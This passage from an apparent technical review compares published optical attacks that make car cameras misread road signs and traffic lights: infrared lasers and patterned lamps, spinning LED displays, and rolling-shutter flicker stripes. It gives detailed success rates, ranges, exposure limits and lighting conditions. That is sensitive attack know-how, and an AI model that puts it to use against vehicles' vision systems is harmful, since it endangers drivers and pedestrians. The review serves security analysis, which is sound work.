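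| Result counted as success | Any wrong label, or no sign detected | A chosen label, any wrong label or no sign detected, counted separately | Any wrong label |
| Highest speed tested | 13 km/h | 30 km/h | 10 km/h |
| Successful frames in moving tests | 80–100% | 80–99% | 23–98% |

### Lighting the sign instead of the lens

A sign stands still, but it scatters light in many directions, so only a small part of the laser or lamp light reaches any one lens. How visible the infrared is there depends on its strength relative to the daylight from the sign:

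relative strength of the infrared = infrared signal from the sign ÷ daylight signal from the sign

The infrared and visible light come from the same surface, so they weaken in much the same way as the camera moves away. If infrared makes a patch of the sign 50% brighter for a camera 10 metres away, it also makes it about 50% brighter at 40 metres, although the patch covers fewer pixels. By contrast, the image of a small lamp pointed at the lens can turn white as the car approaches.

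More daylight lowers the ratio. If the daylight doubles and the infrared stays the same, the infrared makes the patch only 25% brighter. Sato and colleagues ran their daytime tests at an average of 982 lux, and Zimmer and colleagues ran their outdoor tests at about 1,000 lux. Both levels are well below sunshine, at roughly a fortieth of the 40,000 lux reported for noon in the *GhostImage* experiment.

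Lux figures also leave out infrared, which is plentiful in sunlight but scarce in white LED lighting. A camera without an infrared filter can therefore receive much more competing infrared at 1,000 lux outdoors than at 1,000 lux in an LED-lit room.

The sign's surface also affects the attack. Most road signs are retroreflective, which means they return much of a car's headlight beam towards the car. They may also return some of an attacker's light towards the attacker instead of the camera. When Sato and colleagues moved the camera 1.5 metres sideways from the laser, the brightness that the laser added fell by up to 18%. Zimmer and colleagues found a larger effect five metres from the sign and 2.5 metres to the side, where only 50% to 60% of their patterns worked. They attribute this to a weaker reflection at that angle.

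Laser light adds a further complication called speckle, a grainy pattern of bright and dark dots in the camera image. The light's waves are in step with one another, so light scattered from different points on a rough surface adds up in some directions and cancels out in others. The pattern therefore changes with the viewing angle. Light from an ordinary lamp produces no strong speckle.

### A laser reflected off the sign

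Sato and colleagues used aluminium stop signs and American 25 mph speed-limit signs. They tested two car cameras, a Raspberry Pi camera and a Microsoft webcam. Someone had removed the infrared-cut filter from one of the car cameras, so its results apply to the modified camera.

The researchers tested both single-stage and two-stage recognition systems, but for the two-stage systems they cropped the sign by hand and tested only the classifier. Successful attacks usually stopped single-stage systems from detecting the sign, while they caused two-stage classifiers to mislabel it.

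The attack succeeded 100% of the time indoors, at 100 lux and three metres from the sign, against every network tested with the main car camera. The paper also reports a 100% success rate for all four cameras, but its table lists 90% for one classifier with the modified car camera.

For comparison, randomly placed laser spots never fooled three of the four networks tested on the stop sign and fooled the fourth 20% of the time, so the design of the spots clearly made the difference there. On the speed-limit sign, random spots fooled the two single-stage systems 60% and 100% of the time. The second of these systems was weak even without a laser, scoring only 18.3 out of 100 on a standard measure of detection accuracy, so its failure is little evidence of how well a better detector would have performed.

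The effect of changing the camera's distance also depended on the detector. The team prepared an attack on the stop sign for a camera six metres away. YOLOv3 missed the sign every time at that distance but found it every time at four, five and seven metres. A newer version, YOLOv5, missed it in 10% of cases at four metres, 90% at five and 100% at six and seven. Faster R-CNN missed it every time at all four distances. An approaching car is six metres from the sign only momentarily, so an attack that works only at that distance would cause a very brief error.

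In the outdoor driving tests, a car carrying a camera approached the sign from 12 metres away at 5, 8 and 13 kilometres per hour. The success rate was the share of frames with a false result. The table shows the range across the three speeds for the main car camera. ARTS and LISA are collections of American signs, and GTSRB is a German one.

| Sign | Classifier's training images | Night | Day |
|---|---|---|---|
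| Stop | ARTS | 100% | 91–100% |
| Stop | GTSRB | 85–99% | 80–88% |
| Speed limit | ARTS | 100% | 100% |
| Speed limit | LISA | 99–100% | 100% |

Sato and colleagues report a success rate of at least 80.5% outdoors. This is high for a moving camera, and the modified car camera gave similar results. But the lowest rate came at the highest speed. With the GTSRB classifier at night, success on the stop sign fell from 99% at 5 kilometres per hour to 92% at 8 and 85% at 13. The tests do not show whether this decline would continue at normal road speeds, such as 50 kilometres per hour, at which a car covers the last 12 metres in less than a second.

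For the daytime tests, Sato and colleagues also halved the distance between the laser and the sign to get enough light onto the sign safely. The similar day and night success rates therefore do not mean that daylight had little effect. The team expects the attack to fail in strong sunshine unless the laser is in the most hazardous class, which they avoided testing for safety reasons.

The study's longest reported range, 25 metres, is again the distance between the laser and its target, not between the sign and the car. The figure comes from tests with one classifier and the speed-limit sign. Beyond 25 metres, the success rate fell to zero because the beam spread out and the speckle weakened.

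### Why red signs were harder to alter

The laser attack worked better on the speed-limit sign than on the stop sign. Sato and colleagues prepared attacks at 100 lux and repeated them under other indoor lighting. The attacks succeeded every time on the white speed-limit sign from 50 to 300 lux, but their success rate on the red stop sign dropped sharply above 230 lux. The team attributes this difference to contrast, because the infrared spot stood out more on white than on red.

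A formula from Zimmer and colleagues helps explain the difference. They photographed signs with and without infrared light, at 100 to 6,000 lux, and described the change in each colour channel as follows:

value with infrared = ordinary value + factor × ordinary red value

The red channel has the largest factor, and all the factors shrink as the surrounding light increases. For example, they might be 0.5 for red, 0.2 for green and 0.3 for blue.

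| Part of a sign | Ordinary light (red, green, blue) | With infrared (red, green, blue) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| White background | 150, 150, 150 | 225, 180, 195 | Grey-white to pink |
| Red background | 150, 30, 30 | 225, 60, 75 | Red to brighter red |
| Black number | 20, 20, 20 | 30, 24, 26 | Almost none |

The white area changes colour, while the red area mostly becomes a brighter red. Software that relies on colour would be more likely to misread the white sign.

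The formula assumes that a surface reflects infrared much as it reflects red light. This was a useful approximation for the signs the team measured, but it does not hold for every surface. Physics World's *Could microscale concave interfaces help self-driving cars read road signs?* describes an experimental sign surface that shows one image in visible light and another in infrared. Two signs that look the same to a driver could therefore respond differently to an infrared lamp if they are made of different materials.

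The laser attack on the stop sign was also less likely to carry over to other software. Sato and colleagues designed attacks for one classifier and tried them on three others. With two sets of training images, this gave six combinations for each sign. The speed-limit attack worked every time in all six combinations, but the stop-sign attack worked in only one.

### An infrared lamp that casts a pattern

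A round laser spot gives an attacker little control over the false label. Zimmer and colleagues instead placed a printed transparent film in front of an 808-nanometre lamp. The marks on the film blocked some of the infrared, so small squares on the sign kept their ordinary colour while the area around them shifted towards red. This pattern was detailed enough to push a classifier towards a particular label.

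The classifier still read the sign correctly when the lamp lit it without a pattern, which is good evidence that the pattern caused the errors. Most tests used a Raspberry Pi camera with no infrared filter. For the stationary tests, the researchers made ten patterns for each kind of change, so a rate of 90% means that nine of the ten worked. In the moving tests, the rate is the share of frames in which the attack worked as the car approached from 30 metres away.

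| Change | Indoors, stationary | Outdoors, stationary | 10 km/h | 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit to a chosen lower limit | 100% | 90% | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Speed limit to a chosen higher limit | 100% | 80% | 93.7% | 90.0% |
| Stop sign to a chosen speed limit | 100% | 100% | 96.3% | 84.5% |
| Sign to any wrong label | 100% | 100% | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| Sign not detected | 100% | 100% | 79.8% | 85.7% |

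These are the strongest results for chosen labels in the three studies, and 30 kilometres per hour is a realistic speed on some streets. But for the first four changes, the researchers gave the classifier cropped pictures of the sign, so these rates do not include errors in finding the sign. The lamp was only two metres from the sign, in surroundings of about 1,000 lux, and its patterns were clearly visible only up to about 1,100 lux.

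The surrounding light was about as bright indoors as outdoors, yet both speed-limit changes worked less often outdoors. The infrared in daylight could explain this, but the difference was only three patterns out of 20. In a separate outdoor test, the team tried to turn a yield sign into a priority-road sign, which means the driver can go first instead of giving way, and succeeded 70% of the time.

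Car headlights made no significant difference at four to nine metres. Zimmer and colleagues point out that European rules limit how much headlight glare reaches the height of a sign. At nine metres, headlights can add only about 22 lux, which is little compared with 1,000 lux.

### Any wrong label or a chosen one

In the moving tests, some chosen labels succeeded more often than "any wrong label", even though every chosen false label is also a wrong label. This is possible because each row of the table represents a different change, with its own patterns. Comparing the rows therefore does not show how hard it is to choose the label.

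The team's simulations allow a clearer comparison, although they also involve different mixes of signs. The researchers digitally added infrared patterns to photographs of German signs and varied the simulated daylight.

| Simulated surrounding light | Stop sign to a chosen speed limit | Any sign to any wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| 10 lux | 76.4% | 95.1% |
| 1,000 lux | 73.4% | 94.9% |
| 2,000 lux | 69.2% | 93.6% |
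| 3,000 lux | 57.2% | 89.0% |
| 4,000 lux | 15.1% | 67.9% |

A chosen label was harder to produce than any wrong label, and its success rate fell sooner as daylight increased. Between 3,000 and 4,000 lux, the chosen-label rate fell by almost three quarters, compared with about a quarter for any wrong label. American signs had higher rates at 4,000 lux, with 59.3% for a chosen speed limit and 81.7% for any wrong label. Zimmer and colleagues attribute the higher rates to the smaller number of sign types the classifier had to distinguish. A car that has to recognise hundreds of signs might therefore be harder to trick into reading a sign as a chosen one.

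The difference also matters when the attacker does not know the car's software. Zimmer and colleagues assume that the attacker can see the classifier's confidence in each label, for example through a debugging connection. They argue that an attacker could also prepare a pattern on a similar classifier and use it against an unknown one. In simulation, patterns made for one network fooled another 56% to 77% of the time. But that test counted any wrong label as a success, so it does not show that an attacker could produce a chosen label on another network as often.

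In the laser experiment, an attacker could reliably cause an error at low speed but often could not predict which error it would be. Sato and colleagues compared the label in each frame with the one their simulation had predicted. In the night drives, the classifiers misread the speed-limit sign in 99% to 100% of frames, but the label matched the prediction in only 0% to 31%. By day, the label matched in 18% to 98% of frames.

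The consequences of a misreading depend on the label the classifier reports. Indoors, most successful attacks on the speed-limit sign made the classifier report a stop sign, which could cause an unnecessary stop. A stop sign misread as a speed limit could send a car into a junction without stopping. A success rate that combines both cases measures how easily light causes misreadings, but not how often they would be the most dangerous kind.

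### A public set of infrared photographs

Zimmer and colleagues also published GTSRB-IR-100, a set of 100 photographs of ten road signs. They photographed each sign from up to five distances, with and without infrared light, and included the light level measured at the sign for each photograph. Half the signs were on stands and half were already in place outdoors. The team says it knows of no other public set of sign photographs with an infrared light source.

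The researchers used the photographs to check their simulation. Computer-generated patterns succeeded 100% of the time when applied to the photographs with real infrared light, and between 88% and 94% of the time with simulated infrared, so the simulation slightly underestimated the attack in this test. The set is useful for such checks, but its ten signs are too few to represent the variety of materials, weather and cameras on real roads.

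### A spinning display in front of the sign

Kühr and colleagues mounted their infrared LEDs on rotating blades that faced approaching cameras. If the blades turn fast enough, the camera records the LEDs' light as a full circle or as separate wedges. Commercial spinning displays use the same effect to show pictures that appear to float.

The camera records the complete shape only if its exposure is long enough:

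exposure time ≥ time the display takes to turn once

Suppose the display takes 20 milliseconds to turn once. A camera that exposes for 20 milliseconds at dusk records the full circle. In bright daylight it might expose for only one millisecond, during which each blade moves through 18 degrees, so the image contains only narrow slices. To complete the circle in that time, the display would have to turn 1,000 times a second. Kühr and colleagues therefore consider the attack practical only at dawn, dusk or night.

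The team tested the attack on a stop sign and a German 30-kilometre-per-hour sign, from 5 to 20 metres away. Twelve networks classified or detected the stop sign, but only the seven trained on German signs could recognise the speed limit. For each test, the team recorded 30 seconds of video and calculated the share of frames with a wrong label.

With a full circle in front of the stop sign, eight of the 12 networks made no errors at five metres. At 20 metres, ten were wrong in every frame, one was wrong in 13.3% of frames, and one, a version of Faster R-CNN, made no errors. One of the ten, a network trained on general photographs, also made errors at 15 and 20 metres with the LEDs off, so its result is not good evidence for the attack.

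Unlike most of the others, this attack generally worked better from farther away. A distant sign covers few pixels, and glare from the LEDs can hide much of its remaining detail. A car might then recognise the stop sign correctly only in the last few metres, and at 50 kilometres per hour it could not stop within five metres.

On the speed-limit sign, by contrast, the circle fooled four of the seven networks in at least 98% of frames at five metres and the other three in less than 5%. Darkness strengthens the LEDs' glare, and in night tests with car headlights, the error rates of two of those three networks at five metres rose from 3.3% to 100% and from 4.1% to 87.9%.

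Even in darkness, the camera did not always capture the complete shape. When the display showed two wedges in front of the stop sign at night, one network's error rate was only 0.2% at 15 metres. Kühr and colleagues attribute the low rate to too short an exposure. Headlights reflecting off the sign may have caused the camera to shorten the exposure, but the paper does not confirm this.

The team had not chosen the false label. In many tests it was "no vehicles", which in Germany is a white disc with a red ring. This is plausible because a bright circle over the middle of a speed-limit sign hides the number and leaves the red ring visible. The simulations had often predicted other labels, partly because the signs' colours looked different in the real tests.

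A version with visible coloured LEDs also suggested that colour matters. Blue, cyan and magenta circles in front of the stop sign caused errors in every frame at all four distances. Red, green and yellow circles caused none at five metres and gave mixed results farther away. The camera in this study recorded infrared as magenta. The infrared display might work less well against a stop sign on a camera that records infrared as a purer red.

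The networks usually recognised both signs correctly when the blades were turning with the LEDs off, so the blades alone do not explain the high error rates. Kühr and colleagues describe the turning blades as nearly transparent, but a passer-by could still notice the device in front of the sign.

In the moving test, a car in an indoor car park approached the speed-limit sign from 30 metres away at up to 10 kilometres per hour. The display was 15 centimetres across. Over five runs, the networks got between 23.1% and 98.2% of frames wrong, depending on the network and the run. For ResNet-50 alone, the share ranged from 28.2% to 64.2%. The test shows that the display can affect a moving camera, but five runs at one low speed give only a rough idea of how consistently it would do so.

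## Road signs altered by flickering LEDs

Visible light passes through an infrared-cut filter, but drivers would normally notice a coloured pattern on a sign. Two research teams hid the pattern from drivers by using LEDs that change colour very quickly. A person sees a steadily lit object, but a camera with a rolling shutter records coloured bands across it because the camera exposes its rows one after another. Unlike the laser in *Rolling Colors*, which shines into the camera's lens, the LEDs light the object.

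### Bands on a coffee mug

Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Perturbations*, lit everyday objects with two colour LEDs, photographed them with a Samsung Galaxy S7 phone, and gave the photographs to ResNet-101, a neural network trained to recognise 1,000 kinds of object. The network recognised a coffee mug correctly under steady light, but under flickering light it labelled the mug "perfume", the false label the team had chosen, in 84% of 167 photographs taken from different angles.

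Sayles and colleagues had only limited control over the label the network gave. Each band is horizontal, see-through and a single colour, so the bands cannot form a letter or an outline. The team therefore chose false labels that the network already tended to give under flickering light, but the results still varied widely. In simulation, the network labelled a street sign as a park bench in 99% of images, but a rifle as binoculars in only 35%.

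The objects stood still, and the network classified each photograph separately. The researchers expected the attack to suit dim rooms or controlled indoor lighting, for example near a home security camera. However, cameras use longer exposures in dim rooms, which blurs the bands. For most physical tests, the researchers chose a very short exposure of 1/2000 of a second.

### Why long exposures and distance blur the bands

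Each row of the image records the average of the light that reaches it during its exposure. Two rows exposed at almost the same time collect almost the same light, so the LEDs give them almost the same tint. The overlap depends on the delay between the rows:

share of the exposure that two rows have in common = 1 − (delay between the rows ÷ exposure time)

If the delay between the starts of two rows' exposures is longer than the exposure itself, the exposures don't overlap. Suppose a sensor starts exposing 30 rows per millisecond and a nearby sign is 120 rows high in the image. Two rows separated by a quarter of the sign's height then start 1 millisecond apart. From twice as far away, the sign is only 60 rows high, so the delay falls to half a millisecond.

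| Height of the sign in the image | Overlap with a 1-millisecond exposure | Overlap with a 4-millisecond exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 120 rows | 0% | 75% |
| 60 rows | 50% | 87.5% |

With no overlap, the two rows can have completely different tints. With 87.5%, they look much alike, and the sign appears almost evenly lit.

The attack works best at short exposures. In a separate test of exposure, Sayles and colleagues obtained the chosen label about 94% of the time at 1/750 of a second (1.3 milliseconds) or less. The attack stopped working at exposures longer than 1/250 of a second (4 milliseconds). *VDFP* (2026), which describes software for removing flicker bands from video, also notes that shorter exposures typically make the bands worse.

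### Why the labels change from frame to frame

The bands stay in the same place from one frame to the next only if the light flickers in step with the car's camera. Otherwise they land a little higher or lower each time. If they move 20 rows per frame, a band crosses a sign 120 rows high in six frames, or a fifth of a second at 30 frames a second. The classifier receives a different pattern in each frame, so its output may change from "stop" to "no entry" and back.

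Holding the bands still in the image is only a partial solution. The sign grows and shifts in the image as the car approaches, so different bands fall on it.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*, tried to solve both problems with a system called GhostStripe. They call an attack stable if the software gives the sign the same wrong label over enough consecutive frames. Labels that keep changing could alert the car to a fault and make it stop safely or return control to the driver. The extended journal version, *Invisible Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025), adds tests with another classifier, another camera and a reflective sign.

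### GhostStripe on the road

The team placed LEDs near a full-size stop sign and mounted a camera behind a car's windscreen. The camera, a Leopard Imaging AR023ZWDR, is the default main camera in the reference design for Baidu Apollo. The car drove towards the sign at about 10 kilometres per hour on a partly cloudy day, and the camera recorded the sign from 32 metres away to 10 metres. One network found the sign, and a second, trained on German signs, classified it. Without the attack, the classifier was correct in every frame.

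GhostStripe has two versions. The first needs no access to the car. Roadside equipment tracks the car and adjusts the light, but the attacker cannot control where the bands fall on the sign, so the false label is unpredictable. The second adds a device inside the car, which lets the attacker place the bands and choose the label. In the road tests, the team chose "priority road", which would mean that the car has right of way.

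The table gives averages over the test runs. The main wrong label is "priority road" when there was a device in the car, and otherwise the most common wrong label in that run.

| Light on the stop sign | Frames with any wrong label | Frames with the main wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Random bands | Almost none | Almost none |
| Method of Sayles and colleagues, with drifting bands | 54.5% | 22.4% |
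| GhostStripe without access to the car | 81.5% | About 50% |
| GhostStripe with a device in the car, but no adjustment as the car moved | 48.2% | 35.3% |
| GhostStripe with a device in the car | At least 89.5% in every run | 83.2% |

Drifting bands made the classifier mislabel the sign in more than half the frames, but the wrong labels usually differed between frames. Guo and colleagues measured this variation as the entropy of the labels over periods of 1.5 seconds. Entropy is 0 if every frame has the same label, 1 if the frames split evenly between two labels, and 2 if they split evenly among four. With drifting bands, entropy averaged 2.55, about the same as an even split among six labels. With the device in the car, no run averaged more than 1.28.

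The version of GhostStripe that needs no access to the car gave uneven results. Half its runs produced a wrong label in at least 96.8% of frames, but the average was 81.5%, so a minority must have done far worse. The headline figure, a stable wrong label in up to 94% of frames, comes from this version's best run. The best run with the device in the car exceeded 97%.

Guo and colleagues also write that the first version does no worse than the second in 51% of cases, but they understate the typical gap by comparing the first version's runs with the second version's worst run.

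To see whether a car could notice the attack, the team simulated an alarm that sounds when the labels vary too much. When the alarm's false alarm rate was about 0.2%, the version with the device escaped detection in 73.3% of runs and the version without access in 55.6%. At a stricter setting, with a false alarm rate of about 5%, the version with the device escaped detection in only about 30% of runs. The method with drifting bands hardly ever escaped detection.

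The version with the device did about as well at 20 and 30 kilometres per hour as at 10. The team did not test higher speeds and acknowledges that equipment delays could matter at those speeds. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car would cover the 22 metres of the test in 1.6 seconds.

The bands barely affected the first network, which still found the sign and drew an accurate box around it. In a separate simulation, the team tried to keep a detector from finding the stop sign. This worked less well overall than changing the label, and it needed shorter exposures and distances.

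### Other signs and labels

With a stationary camera 16 metres away, the version without access made the classifier misread a 30-kilometre-per-hour sign in 92.3% of frames, a stop sign in 89.8% and an 80-kilometre-per-hour sign in 75.0%. The rate for a yield sign was only 54.8%. Guo and colleagues attribute this to its upside-down triangular shape, which coloured bands cannot disguise.

The version with the device often had a success rate above 90% for a chosen label, but the published list includes only false labels that succeeded in more than 60% of frames and whose meaning conflicts with the real sign. It contains six labels for the stop sign and one for the yield sign, out of the 43 kinds of sign the classifier can recognize. The list is good evidence that some dangerous changes are possible, but an attacker could not choose any label at will.

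### What the attacker needs to know

Even the version of the attack that needs no access to the car requires the attacker to know the camera's specifications and have a copy of the classifier. The results above come from tests in which the researchers also knew the classifier's internal workings. When they could only run it and read its output, the average share of wrong labels on the road fell from 81.5% to 73.4%. For the stationary yield sign, the rate fell from 54.8% to zero.

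The team also tested the recorded road images on a second classifier, which it had not designed the attack for. Both versions of the attack worked less well, and the version with the device weakened much more. Its light is tuned to make one network output one particular label, while the other version only has to cause some error. The two classifiers recognised the same set of German signs, so a commercial system could differ more from the team's classifier than the second one did.

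The second version requires far more of the attacker, who has to fit a device to the camera's power cable without the owner finding it. That same car then has to approach the prepared sign. Guo and colleagues suggest that a dishonest garage could fit the device during maintenance. Sayles and colleagues object to attacks that alter a system's images digitally because an attacker with that much access could do something simpler and more effective, and the same objection applies here. The 83.2% figure therefore shows what flickering light can do when the attacker has unusually good control, but it is weak evidence of the risk from a stranger at the roadside.

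Neither version can affect several cars at once because, as Guo and colleagues explain, the light suits only one model of car and one approaching vehicle at a time.

### Whether people would notice

The team calls the bands invisible because people usually stop seeing flicker somewhere between 50 and 90 hertz. It did not test whether anyone would notice GhostStripe, and lists this as future work.

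Davis, Hsieh and Lee (2015), in *Humans perceive flicker artifacts at 500 Hz*, found that viewers could see disturbances at more than 500 hertz when a display contained fine, sharp edges. A quick eye movement can also make a flashing light look like a row of separate dashes. Stanikunas, Bliumas and colleagues (2026), in *Perisaccadic perception of flashing stimulus*, studied this effect with lights flashing at 50 to 3,500 hertz. According to *A Cerebral Basis for Visual Discomfort and Visual Stress*, the dashes are easiest to see when they stand out from their surroundings, for example at night.

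None of these studies used a lit road sign, so they do not establish that a driver would notice GhostStripe, but they do show that "invisible" is too strong a word. The LEDs also make the sign look brighter, although a passer-by might take them for ordinary sign lighting.

### Daylight, distance and exposure on the road

Strong daylight overwhelms the LEDs' light. In tests on a one-tenth-scale model road, the attacker's chosen label appeared less often as the surrounding light increased. Guo and colleagues warn that direct sun on a sign, usually over 100,000 lux, could prevent the attack. They do not give light levels for the road tests, so "normal daytime" in those tests could cover a wide range of brightness.

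In dimmer surroundings, the attack worked about equally well on a matte stop sign and a reflective one. In brighter surroundings, it weakened more with distance on the reflective sign, probably because that surface sent less of the LEDs' light towards the camera. This is a significant limit, since most real road signs are reflective.

The LEDs stand out best at dusk, but the camera's exposure is also longer then, which blurs the bands. The attack is therefore likely to work best in light brighter than dusk but dimmer than full sun, as on the partly cloudy days of the road tests.

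On the road, the version with the device produced a wrong label in 77.6% of frames when the camera first recorded the whole sign, and the chosen label in 46.7%. Within 25 metres, these rates rose above 97% and 80%. From farther away, the light is weaker and the sign covers fewer rows. A shorter focal length also makes the sign smaller in the image, and it weakened the attack on the second camera.

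The averages may understate the importance of the early frames. Guo and colleagues argue that later readings could replace earlier ones as the car gets closer. But Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, found that commercial systems commonly keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. They tested stickers on signs, not flickering light. In a car with such a system, a few correct readings at 30 metres might be enough to keep the stop sign in memory, even if almost every later frame were wrong.

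Exposure time had the clearest effect. On the model road, the chosen label appeared reliably at exposures of 1/750 of a second or less, at distances equivalent to 10 to 30 metres. At 1/500 of a second, it appeared reliably only within about 17.5 metres. At 1/250 of a second it never appeared, although other wrong labels remained common at short range.

Guo and colleagues consider this a minor obstacle, because a moving car usually needs an exposure shorter than 1/500 of a second to avoid motion blur. But car cameras also have to record LED traffic lights without flicker. TIER IV recommends an exposure of about 11 milliseconds for this, nearly three times the exposure at which the chosen label disappeared. eeNews Europe's *CMOS automotive camera with LED flicker mitigation and HDR imaging* describes a Sony sensor that works this way.

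A camera with such a long exposure would probably blur GhostStripe's bands into a nearly even tint. The protection may be incomplete because many car cameras combine long exposures with short ones, which could still record the bands. Guo and colleagues do not report testing a camera with flicker reduction switched on.

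## Wavelength, power and distance compared

The longest range in each published experiment varies from 2 to 80 metres. Ranking these ranges would be misleading because some are measured from a light source to a camera, some from a light source to a sign or traffic light, and some from a sign to a camera.

| Experiment | Kind of light | Where it falls | What the distance measures | Longest range | Surrounding light | Car's speed |
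|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petit and colleagues | Visible laser, white and infrared LEDs | Camera lens | Source to camera | 2 m | Dark and lit rooms | Stationary |
| Man and colleagues | Visible projector light | Camera lens | Projector to camera | 5 m | Indoors; noon, dusk and night outdoors | Stationary |
| Wang and colleagues | Infrared LEDs in a model traffic light | Camera lens | False lamp to car | About 10 m | Mainly night | No figure |
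| Yan and colleagues | Visible laser | Camera lens | Laser to camera | 35 m stationary, 80 m moving | Outdoors, no figure | Up to 20 km/h |
| Bhupathiraju and colleagues | Visible and infrared lasers | Traffic light | Laser to traffic light | 25 m | Dim room | Camera at 2.6 km/h in a separate test |
| Sato and colleagues | Infrared laser | Road sign | Laser to sign | 25 m | Up to 982 lux in the driving tests | Up to 13 km/h in separate tests |
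| Guo and colleagues | Flickering coloured LEDs | Road sign | Sign to camera | 32 m | Partly cloudy day | Up to 30 km/h |
| Zimmer and colleagues | Infrared lamp | Road sign | Sign to camera | 30 m | About 1,000 lux | Up to 30 km/h |
| Kühr and colleagues | Infrared LEDs in front of a sign | Camera lens | Sign to camera | 20 m stationary, 30 m moving | Indoors, and in the dark with headlights | Up to 10 km/h |
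| Domeke and colleagues | Pulsed lamp | Camera lens | Lamp to camera | 3 m | Low light indoors; outdoors, no figure | Stationary |

### Two distances in one attack

The 80 metres in *Rolling Colors* and the 50 metres that Liu and colleagues report are laser-to-camera distances, which indicate how far from the car an attacker could stand. The 32 metres in the GhostStripe test is a sign-to-camera distance, which indicates how much of the approach the false reading could cover. The larger figure in *Rolling Colors* therefore does not mean that the effect lasted longer than in the GhostStripe test.

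When the light falls on a sign or traffic light, both distances matter.

| Test | Light source to sign or traffic light | Sign or traffic light to camera |
|---|---|---|
| Bhupathiraju and colleagues, longest range | 25 m | 10 m |
| Sato and colleagues, driving at night | 3 m | 12 m and less |
| Sato and colleagues, driving by day | 1.5 m | 12 m and less |
| Zimmer and colleagues, driving | 2 m | 30 m and less |

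In the driving tests with infrared light on a sign, the source was never more than three metres from the sign. Sato and colleagues write in their introduction that the attack works by day and by night with the laser up to 25 metres from the sign, but in their outdoor daytime tests the laser was 1.5 metres away. Pavlitska and colleagues report a range of up to 25 metres and a success rate of up to 100% for the laser attack on traffic lights, but the two figures come from different tests.

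### How light weakens with distance

The light that reaches a lens depends on how widely the source has spread it:

irradiance = light power ÷ area the light covers

A lamp spreads its light in a cone. At twice the distance, the cone is twice as wide and twice as high, so the same light covers four times the area and the irradiance falls to a quarter. At ten times the distance, it falls to a hundredth.

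A laser beam also widens, but much more slowly. In the roadside test by Yan and colleagues, the beam was about 0.8 centimetres wide at the device and 15 centimetres wide at 40 metres, a divergence of about 0.2 degrees. A lamp with a 60-degree cone would light a circle 46 metres wide at the same distance. For equal power, the laser's irradiance there would be about 95,000 times the lamp's.

At long range, the laser's irradiance falls almost as fast as the inverse-square law predicts. Between 1 and 2 metres, this beam widens from about 1.2 to 1.5 centimetres and loses about 40% of its irradiance. Between 20 and 40 metres, it nearly doubles in width and loses more than 70%, close to the 75% that a lamp would lose. The laser's advantage at long range comes mostly from its narrow starting width.

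A narrow beam is also hard to keep on a lens. At 40 metres, an aiming error of a tenth of a degree moves the spot by seven centimetres. A lens at the centre of a 15-centimetre beam would end up almost at its edge, and a beam one centimetre wide would miss the lens completely. A wider beam tolerates larger aiming errors, but less of its light enters the camera. A lens five millimetres across catches only about a thousandth of a 15-centimetre beam, and the rest lands on the car around the camera or on the people inside.

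Sato and colleagues compare their laser with the infrared LEDs that Wang and colleagues used, and by their figures the LEDs needed more than a thousand times as much power. LEDs do need more power here because their light spreads much faster, but the size of the difference is less meaningful. Wang and colleagues label the wattage "IR light intensity" without saying whether it is the electricity the LEDs consumed or the light they emitted. The attacks also had different tasks. The LEDs had to look like a lit lamp to a car several metres away, while the laser only had to change part of a sign close to it.

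A sign's rough surface scatters laser light in all directions, whereas a mirror would keep the beam tightly focused. Sato and colleagues explain this scattering, although earlier in the same paper they suggest that the beam can stay focused after reflecting off a sign. Apart from its grainy speckle, the reflected light spreads much as it would from any other lit surface. A laser can therefore increase the possible distance between the attacker and the sign, but it does little to increase the distance between the sign and the car.

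The distance from the camera to the sign matters less than the inverse-square law suggests, because a lit patch on the sign covers fewer pixels from farther away but stays about as bright in each of them. The camera does lose detail with distance. At 30 pixels per degree, a sign 60 centimetres across is about 103 pixels wide at 10 metres and 34 at 30 metres, so a fine pattern on it eventually blurs away.

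Greater distance can even help an attack that hides a sign's detail with glare. When Kühr and colleagues put a ten-centimetre display showing a full circle in front of a speed-limit sign, one network made no errors at five metres but was wrong in every frame at 10, 15 and 20 metres. The team did no stationary tests beyond 20 metres, so the effect may extend farther.

### Visible or infrared

Visible light can match the colour of the lamp it imitates and passes through an infrared-cut filter, but people can see it. Someone in the car might notice a bright coloured light shining at the windscreen, and a passer-by might notice that a lamp on a traffic light is lit when it should be dark.

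Most people cannot see infrared light, but it shows up in images as a colour that depends on the camera. In indoor tests with a 780-nanometre laser, Sato and colleagues found that all but the weakest light raised the image's blue values more than its red or green values. Zimmer and colleagues used an 808-nanometre lamp with a different camera and found the largest change in red. An attack that depends on a particular shade may therefore fail on another make of camera, while the make matters less for an attack that only has to disturb the image.

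Within the infrared range, longer wavelengths are harder to see, but most sensors respond to them more weakly. When Sato and colleagues repeated their attack with lasers at 830 and 980 nanometres, it worked every time with both. An infrared-cut filter therefore stops such attacks only if it blocks the whole near-infrared range.

### Too little light and too much

A laser adds less brightness to a camera image when the scene is already bright. Sato and colleagues measured this indoors and found that the added brightness fell with the logarithm of the room's light level. If they used base-10 logarithms, ten times as much room light would reduce the added brightness by about 40 units on a 0 to 255 scale. Part of this loss comes from automatic exposure.

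In the tests by Zimmer and colleagues, the first lamp worked only in surroundings of up to 300 lux, and a stronger replacement worked up to about 1,100 lux. Outdoors, a light would have to be roughly 40 times as strong to stand out as well in noon light of 40,000 lux as it does at 1,000 lux, and about 100 times as strong in direct sun of 100,000 lux. These ratios are only approximate for infrared, because lux measures only visible light.

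Optical injection is still physically possible in strong sunlight, but not with the small, cheap or inconspicuous light sources that several of the attacks depend on. This is the main reason so many of the tests took place indoors, at dusk or at night.

The upper limit on brightness depends on the attacker's goal. An imitation of a coloured lamp fails if the pixels saturate, but making a system misread a sign does not require a particular colour. When Sato and colleagues made the laser spot so strong that more than half its pixels were saturated, all the two-stage classifiers they tested with their main camera still misread the signs every time. A false traffic signal must therefore be bright enough to show up in daylight but not so bright that it saturates the pixels, while cruder attacks need only meet the first condition.

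### What the beam could do to people's eyes

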